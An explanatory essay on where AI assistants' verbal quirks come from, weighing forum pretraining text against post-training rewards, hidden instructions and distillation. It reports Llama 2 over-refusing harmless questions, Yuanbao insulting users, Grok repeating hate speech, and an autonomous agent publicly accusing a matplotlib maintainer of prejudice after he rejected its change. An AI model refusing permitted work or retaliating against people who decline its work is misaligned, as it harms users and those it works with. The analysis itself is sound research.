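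There is better evidence that safety training causes lecturing. Assistants often moralise when they refuse a harmless request because it looks dangerous. In 2023, researchers published XSTest, which measures this over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Outright refusals fell by more than half when the researchers removed the safety instructions that Meta had supplied as a default prompt. The model still refused some questions, and the researchers suspected that it had learned to react to individual words.

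Anthropic changed how much its models lectured by changing the written principles it used in training. In Constitutional AI, a method it described in 2022, a model compares answers according to these principles, and its choices provide the reward signal. With too much of this training, models became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. When Anthropic published Claude's principles in 2023, it said it had added some because the model had sometimes become judgemental or annoying.

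Those reassurances show the therapy-like tone that futurecitizen attributes to Reddit. They became a habit during reinforcement learning, without any new text from Reddit, so the reward signal must have reinforced them. The model could still have learned the wording in pretraining, whether from Reddit, self-help books or counselling websites. An Olmo 3 assistant kept telling users that their feelings were valid even after researchers filtered its later training data, which suggests that the phrase can originate in pretraining.

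A forum may thus supply the words of a lecture while the developers' rules determine how often users hear it. No one has measured Reddit's influence on the words, but researchers have changed the rules and seen the frequency of lecturing change, which is much closer to a test of whether one depends on the other.

### Are assistants as terse as forum members?

In the first large comparison of ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, Kabir and colleagues gave 517 of the site's questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and compared its answers with the human answers the askers had accepted. ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer, averaging 266 tokens against 214 for the human answers.

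The human answers also varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of 246 tokens against 88 for ChatGPT. Since length can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average implies that many human answers were short and a few were very long. A beginner on Stack Overflow might get two lines or a very long answer, while ChatGPT usually wrote a few paragraphs.

Two of the researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence. 77% of the answers contained something redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary, such as a restatement of the question or a long definition. The share was 87% for how-to questions and 60% for debugging. They didn't label the human answers this way, so the token counts are the only direct comparison between the two.

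In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers were also more formal and less negative than the human ones. Twelve programmers compared pairs of answers without knowing which was ChatGPT's, and preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time. They said they preferred those answers because they were thorough and used polished language, even though some were wrong.

The results count against the simplest version of the forum theory, in which assistants copy the manner of the site where programmers ask questions. If they did, ChatGPT's answers to the same questions should have been shorter and less polite than they were. The evidence is limited, because GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the accepted answers leave out the brusque comments around them.

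### What do people reward when they compare answers?

The preferences of people who rate answers are a likely reason for the extra words. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits raters prefer. They mainly used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for one. For each of 10,000 conversations, another model judged which answer showed more of a given trait, and the researchers checked how often users had voted for that answer.

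They combined the results into a score called strength:

strength = relevance × (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of conversations in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. Agreement is the share of those conversations in which users preferred that answer, and chance would give 0.5. Suppose one answer is wordier in 80% of conversations, and users prefer it in 60% of those. The strength is then 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.16, which matches verbosity's actual score.

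| Trait of the answer | Strength in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident | 0.10 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

A model that learned from these votes would tend to become longer-winded and more confident. It would also refuse less, so the votes are an unlikely source of over-refusal. The preference for length depended on the task, as users liked longer song lyrics and CVs but preferred concise professional emails. Findeis and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't show that voters chose an answer because of the trait. Voters may have preferred longer answers because they covered more of the question.

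In a second dataset, experts, ordinary annotators and GPT-4 Turbo all favoured wordier answers. The experts favoured them least and the model most, so developers who replace human ratings with a model's might get a slightly wordier assistant.

The researchers also compared six assistants with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. A positive score means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o did.

| Model | More verbose | More concise |
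|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | −0.42 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| Grok 4 | 0.61 | −0.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 | −0.21 | 0.34 |

GPT-5 was the only one less verbose than GPT-4o. Someone who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 might have found it curt and suspected that its training data included too much text from some forum. This comparison can't rule out that explanation, because the two models' pretraining data may well differ.

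Two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick provide a cleaner comparison. Meta entered an experimental version in Chatbot Arena around the time it released a different one to the public. On the same prompts, the Arena version was more verbose in almost every case (a strength of 0.97), and its enthusiasm score was 0.95. If the two versions share a base model, as their names suggest, Meta produced this difference after pretraining. A developer can therefore make an assistant chatty or brief without changing the amount of forum text in its training data.

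### Did ChatGPT learn to take a winter break?

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving short answers or refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI said on X that this wasn't intentional and that it was looking into a fix. According to Science Times' *AI Experiencing Mental Health Issues* (2023), a user called Mike Swoopskee suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and leave bigger projects until the new year. His reasoning was the same as in the theories about Stack Overflow and Reddit, though he didn't blame a particular forum.

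This theory was unusually easy to test because a tester could put a date in the model's hidden prompt. Rob Lynch, a developer, gave a model the same coding task many times, with a date in either May or December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that the answers were 5% shorter with the December date.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result, even with 240 answers. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he also objected to Lynch's statistics because the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't follow a normal distribution. The failed replication is the more serious problem, since a standard comparison of averages works reasonably well for large samples even when the lengths are skewed.

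But Arawjo's test may have been too small to settle the matter. If he divided the 240 answers equally between the two dates, and their lengths had a standard deviation of 20% of the average, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The test would then detect a true difference of 5% only about half the time.

Even if the effect was real, it was too small to explain the complaints. Few users would notice an answer that was 5% shorter, and shorter answers wouldn't account for refusals. James Zou, quoted in CIO Dive, made a more ordinary comparison. He considered the reports of laziness similar to the unintended changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described in a study he had co-written earlier that year.

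Lynch's method could also help test theories about forums. A researcher could present the same beginner's question as a chat message, a Stack Overflow post and a post on a gentler forum, then measure how curt the answers are. Curter answers to the Stack Overflow version would show that the model associates curtness with Stack Overflow, but not that its ordinary curtness came from there. If the model made no such association, the forum theory would be much less plausible.

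### Do assistants sound like Reddit users?

If an assistant's manner were an average of the forums it learned from, its replies should resemble those of forum members answering the same posts. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich (2025), in *Who are you, ChatGPT?*, compared replies from six models with those of Reddit users. They collected open-ended questions from 175 subreddits, on subjects such as health, technology and entertainment, along with people's replies of 100 to 300 words. They had each model write thousands of replies to a sample of the same posts.

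A classifier trained on Reddit discussions scored every reply for personality traits from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores for agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion and instability), with the models at their least random setting. The last column uses the averages and standard deviations to estimate roughly how many replies in 1,000 would be very disagreeable, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. "Very disagreeable" means at least two standard deviations below the human average.

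| Author | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Very disagreeable replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.309 | 0.512 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.330 | 0.518 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.354 | 0.493 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.376 | 0.483 | 5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.395 | 0.442 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.400 | 0.476 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.416 | 0.450 | 3 |

All six models were more agreeable than the Reddit users. Claude's average was about a third of a human standard deviation above the users', and Llama's was about 1.6 standard deviations above. Five of the models were also less neurotic than the users, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher, so Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's conclusion that the models were less neurotic does not hold for all six.

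The researchers had told the models to "behave like several social media users" and make the replies diverse, so the results describe the models' imitations of Reddit users, not the Assistant's usual manner. The imitations were still too agreeable, which the researchers suggest reflects training to be cooperative. The classifier could also be reacting to stock phrases, such as "I'm so glad you shared this", rather than to a deeper difference in attitude.

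In most cases the models' scores were also slightly more spread out than the human scores, possibly because the models were asked for diverse replies. Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors*, report the opposite, that text from language models varies too little.

### How can a polite assistant still insult someone?

The calculation in the table implies that Claude's replies would be more agreeable than people's on average, but that 14 in every 1,000 would still be as disagreeable as the worst 2% or so of Reddit comments. That rate comes from an imitation exercise and is surely far too high for ordinary chats, where insults are rare. But a popular assistant has so many conversations that someone will encounter even very rare behaviour.

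In January 2026, a user of Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, reported that it had insulted him twice in two hours while he was asking it to change some code. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that the replies included "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?" Nothing Cursor's assistant wrote sounds as much like an irritated forum member. Some people suspected that a human had written the replies, but Tencent said its logs showed no sign of this and called them a "low-probability anomaly".

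A month later, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year greeting image and kept revising his request. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports that the image eventually contained an obscene insult about his mother in place of the greeting. Tencent attributed this to abnormal output in a conversation with several rounds of requests.

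Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day. If they had 20 million conversations a day and one in ten million contained an insult, two people a day would be insulted and could post a screenshot. Ordinary tests would almost never find behaviour that rare. If researchers read 10,000 replies and see no insults, they can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 20 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 6,000 insults a day.

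The incidents with Cursor and Yuanbao all followed repeated requests to continue or revise something. People helping others often lose patience at that point, so a model that had learned to predict such conversations might sometimes produce an impatient reply. Post-training makes this less likely but leaves the other characters in the model, as Lu and colleagues found. The model could have learned the impatience from a programming forum, film dialogue, private chat logs or arguments on social media. Tencent has not traced the insults to any training text, and an obscenity about someone's mother is too common to identify one community.

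Willison (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that submitted a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in response to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers. When the volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. It behaved like a familiar figure in online programming communities, the newcomer who resents a gatekeeper. But whoever sets up such an agent can give it a personality and goals, so its instructions would be the first thing to check.

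## What else produces quirks that look like forum habits?

Outsiders usually have to guess where a quirk came from, but developers can check their training records and the assistant's instructions. In April 2026, OpenAI described using such records to investigate why its models kept mentioning goblins. Anyone who saw only the models' answers might reasonably have blamed a forum about fantasy games.

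### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, just after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one.

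The goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Its hidden instructions told the model to be a playful mentor and celebrate the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average answer without it.

The instructions could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. The investigators looked at answers the models had written during reinforcement learning, and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how strongly the signal favoured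 these answers. But it would take at least 21 datasets to produce this percentage, with 16 favouring the creatures. If either result were equally likely in each dataset, 16 or more out of 21 would favour the creatures only about once in 75 attempts.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training the model also began to mention goblins more often without them, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' answers then became training examples. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigators also found suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were relevant to the question.

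OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes a stopgap instruction that OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

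### Could the goblins still have come from the internet?

OpenAI considered whether its models had picked up a broad internet trend. It argued that a trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT's answers instead of clustering in one personality.

That is a reasonable test of whether goblins had become popular everywhere, but a poor test of whether they came from one community. If a model had learned about goblins from a fantasy gaming forum, an instruction to be nerdy might make it mention them.

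The comparison of rewards is stronger evidence. Training favoured answers with creatures over other answers to the same tasks, and goblins became more common as that training continued. The pretraining text was already fixed by then, so it can't explain the increase by itself. Repeating the training without the reward and counting the goblins again would be a stronger test, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

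The investigation also explains only why the model came to use "goblin" more often, not where it got the word. A reward can reinforce a word only if the model already uses it sometimes. The model probably learned in pretraining that a playful enthusiast might call a small software fault a goblin or gremlin. It could have learned this from fantasy novels, gaming forums or engineers' jokes about gremlins in the machine. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The model could therefore have picked up the word from a forum, even though the reward made it a quirk.

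### Why do chatbots say "delve"?

"Delve" is another word that chatbots became known for, and the usual theory is that they picked it up from the people who rated their answers. AI companies often hire people in countries such as Nigeria to compare answers. The journalist Alex Hern wrote in The Guardian in 2024 that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and suggested that these workers had passed the word on to ChatGPT. Willison summarises Hern's argument in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*.

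The theory has two separate parts. The first is that human feedback made the word more common, and the second is that the raters' dialect was the reason.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) looked for words that chatbots overuse. It searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024, excluding those with an obvious reason, such as "omicron". It kept the 21 that ChatGPT also used more than human authors did. One of them, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

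In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The table shows how often each version used three of the words, per million words.

| Word | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| Firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| Underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

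This is good evidence that post-training caused the overuse, because the post-trained model was built from the base model. It doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible. Meta used both example answers and human preferences, and Juzek and Ward consider the preferences the more plausible cause.

To test whether raters like the overused words, the researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Each person chose between pairs of abstracts that were similar in length and content, with one abstract in each pair containing more of these words. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings favoured the abstracts with more of the words.

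This preference may be due to chance, although Juzek and Ward treat it as clear. Their main test counts every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran an analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The significance test they report for that analysis compares the result with zero instead of 50%.

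The experiment also didn't test "delve", because the researchers had removed abstracts containing the best-known chatbot words. In their earlier study, 201 people in India slightly preferred abstracts that didn't begin with a phrase such as "This article delves into". Juzek and Ward suspect that these participants already associated the word with ChatGPT. Raters who helped train the first version of ChatGPT wouldn't have made that association.

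The evidence for the dialect theory is weaker still. Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in samples of English from different countries and found no variety that used them unusually often. But most of these samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" appeared about once in every 1.7 million words of the 2020 abstracts, so a sample this small could easily miss a real difference between countries.

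Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This makes it odd to single out Nigeria, but it doesn't fully refute Hern, who was writing about business English, not news. Nigeria could also rank below Malaysia and still use the phrase more than Britain or the United States.

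Even if Nigerians use the word more, raters might have favoured it for other reasons. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters tend to be young, or that people skimming unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations from dialect because it had no comparison group in Britain or the United States. A straightforward next step would be to show the same pairs to people in several countries.

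### Did Gemini learn despair from programmers?

In July 2025, a Reddit user left Google's Gemini to fix a compiler bug and came back to a log of its failed attempts. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*, the model had declared itself defeated, then made more than 20 further attempts. It called itself "a monument to hubris" and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) describes similar cases, including one in which Gemini told an engineer, "I quit."

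PC Gamer suggested that Gemini had learned this from programmers who despair online over their code. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Gemini, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". A looping fault could explain why the model repeated a sentence 86 times, but not why the sentence expressed shame or why the model criticized itself before the repetition began.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide better evidence in *Gemma Needs Help*. They tested nine models, including Google's Gemini and its open Gemma models. They gave each model a task and rejected its answers for up to eight turns. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a complete breakdown. On an impossible number puzzle, more than 70% of eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma model reached at least 5. The figure was below 1% for models outside the Gemini and Gemma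 families.

To find out whether the difference came from pretraining, the researchers compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They had every model continue the same partly written replies, taken from conversations in which Gemma had become distressed. Another model had reworded the replies to disguise Gemma's style.

The models continued some replies to number puzzles that had been cut off after 20 tokens, before any emotional language appeared. High frustration appeared in 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's percentages correspond to about 30 and 10 continuations out of 500 per model, all from the same ten openings, so the exact gap is uncertain.

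Other openings stopped just as the emotional language began. On ordinary factual and opinion questions, base OLMo continued with high frustration 14% of the time, compared with 8% for base Gemma and 5% for base Qwen. After pretraining alone, OLMo therefore wrote about despair at least as readily as Gemma. Post-training then reduced the tendency in OLMo and Qwen but increased it in Gemma.

Text by unhappy programmers can't easily explain that difference. The vocabulary doesn't point clearly to programmers either. Gemma's most frustrated replies often used words such as "struggling" and "breath", while Gemini's often used "unacceptable" and "inexcusable". These words could come from a self-help book or a letter of apology as easily as from a programming forum.

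Soligo and colleagues couldn't see how Google had post-trained Gemma, so they don't know what in that training increased its distress. They also had no access to Gemini's base model, so post-training is only a likely explanation for Gemini's distress.

However, the researchers greatly reduced the distress by training Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. But when they started the retrained model near the end of an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, similar to the base model's. The training had made the model much less likely to start a distressed reply, but it could still continue one. Programmers' posts may have contributed to that ability, though no one has traced its source.

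### How can an assistant inherit another chatbot's habits?

A new assistant may also pick up forum-like quirks from an older assistant. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the new model may copy their style as well as their content.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether AI models could identify who had written a passage. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, recognized the earlier models of several Chinese developers but attributed their newest releases to Claude or GPT. This is consistent with reports that the developers had trained on answers from those models. A joint advisory by US agencies, for example, reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that MiniMax had distilled Claude, and MiniMax released its M2.5 model the same month. The models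 tested in the paper attributed M2.5's writing mostly to Claude.

Two developers could reward the same manner independently, so a similar style doesn't prove distillation. But if an assistant did learn to scold from an older assistant's answers, retraining it without Stack Overflow posts might change nothing, because those answers would still contain the scolding.

Chatbot text also reaches new models through the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Since January 2025, the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year.

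People have started to sound more like chatbots. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. A recent forum post could therefore contain a chatbot's phrase even if a person wrote every word. If an influence function ranked that post highly, the forum's users might still have picked up the habit from chatbots.

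Older text avoids this problem. *Who Put the I in AI?* searched the Pile, which predates ChatGPT, and other training data for assistants' stock denials of being conscious. These were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used in post-training. OLMo 2 picked up the habit from examples containing about 0.6 billion tokens, or about 0.015% as many as the 4 trillion used in pretraining.

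### Can a forum affect an answer without being in the training data?

An assistant can also pick up a forum's content or tone from text it reads while answering. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. The article attributed the answer to Google's deal to license Reddit's content, and described people's random posts as poisoning Google's AI.

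But the model didn't need to have learned the recipe in training. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the feature searches the web and bases its answers on the top results, which sometimes included "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". A later report by Fortune (2024) supports this explanation. Some weeks afterward, the feature was still recommending glue, but now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake.

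In this rare case, someone traced an assistant's odd answer to a single forum post. But the assistant had repeated one piece of advice, not picked up a personality trait. Google could also address the problem without retraining the model, by limiting the use of posts from ordinary users.

The posts an assistant reads can also affect its tone. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally restored some old instructions. After testing the instructions in parts, the company blamed three passages that told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, Grok then repeated the hate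 speech it found in a thread.

The timing fits, since the offensive posts appeared during the 16 hours when the old instructions were active. Testing the instructions in parts is also a good method, because it changes the instructions but not the model. But Engadget notes that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted, which is hard to explain as an echo of other people's posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* is also sceptical, attributing the episode to Musk's efforts to give Grok his own political views and noting that little is known about Grok's training data.

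Both explanations may be partly right. A model can follow an instruction to match an extremist's tone only if it has already learned how extremists write.

A conversation can change an assistant's style even without such instructions. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examined conversations that one model began and another took over. The researchers kept the latest request the same but rewrote the earlier replies in the style of a third model. This made the new reply sound more like the third model. The odds that a detector would attribute it to that model rose about sevenfold, or about threefold when the researchers excluded rewrites that had lost some content. A user who pastes a bad-tempered forum thread into a chat might therefore get a sharper answer than usual, but the experiment didn't test hostility.

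### Which observations can separate these causes?

Each cause should leave a somewhat different pattern. The table shows what one would expect if it were the main cause of a quirk.

| Main cause | In the base model | Where the quirk appears | When it starts | With the instructions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum text in pretraining | Already common in similar contexts | Where the context resembles the forum | With a new base model | Usually remains |
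| Rewards or preference data | Much rarer | Most often in the setting that was rewarded, but it can spread | With a new round of post-training | Usually remains |
| Another chatbot's answers | Depends on when developers used them | Alongside the other chatbot's habits | After the other chatbot's release | Usually remains |
| Instructions or posts read while answering | Absent without the same text | In one product or conversation | When the instructions or posts change | Disappears |

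Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows which stage made a quirk common. It doesn't show where the model first learned it, since rewards in post-training can turn a rare expression into a habit. Ideally, the base model should also predate ChatGPT, because newer ones may have learned an assistant's manner from the web. Outsiders can make the comparison only when a developer releases both versions.

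Once researchers find that a quirk is concentrated in one setting, the next step is to change that setting. For the goblins, they could ask the same questions with and without the Nerdy instructions, using copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning. If the instructions produced many mentions of goblins even before reinforcement learning, the model had probably already learned the association. OpenAI tracked the rates with and without the instructions during training and reports that they rose together, but it doesn't report how high they were at the start.

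The date a quirk first appeared can rule out some explanations. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 update, later withdrawn by OpenAI, that made GPT-4o too ready to validate what users said. Because this was an update to an existing model, new pretraining text from a forum is an unlikely cause. But a model can change while keeping its name, so anyone tracking a quirk needs to record the date of each answer. In September 2026, for example, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after launch with a version that had the same name but repeated itself less.

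Wu and colleagues recommend measuring how often an expression appears and, separately, how often it is out of place. Without the second measurement, OpenAI might have wrongly added frogs to its list of animal words suspected of being quirks.

Removing instructions can stop a quirk or let it return. According to xAI, removing three passages stopped Grok's behaviour, so the instructions were at least a trigger. In Codex, the instructions were suppressing a habit the model already had. OpenAI published a command that removes the ban on mentioning creatures, so users can check whether the model starts mentioning goblins again.

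Researchers who test a model without its instructions should leave the chat format in place. *Who Put the I in AI?* tested small models without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, and found that the post-trained models went back to describing themselves much as their base models did. If a quirk disappears when both the instructions and the markers are removed, the instructions may not have caused it, because removing the markers also removes much of the Assistant.
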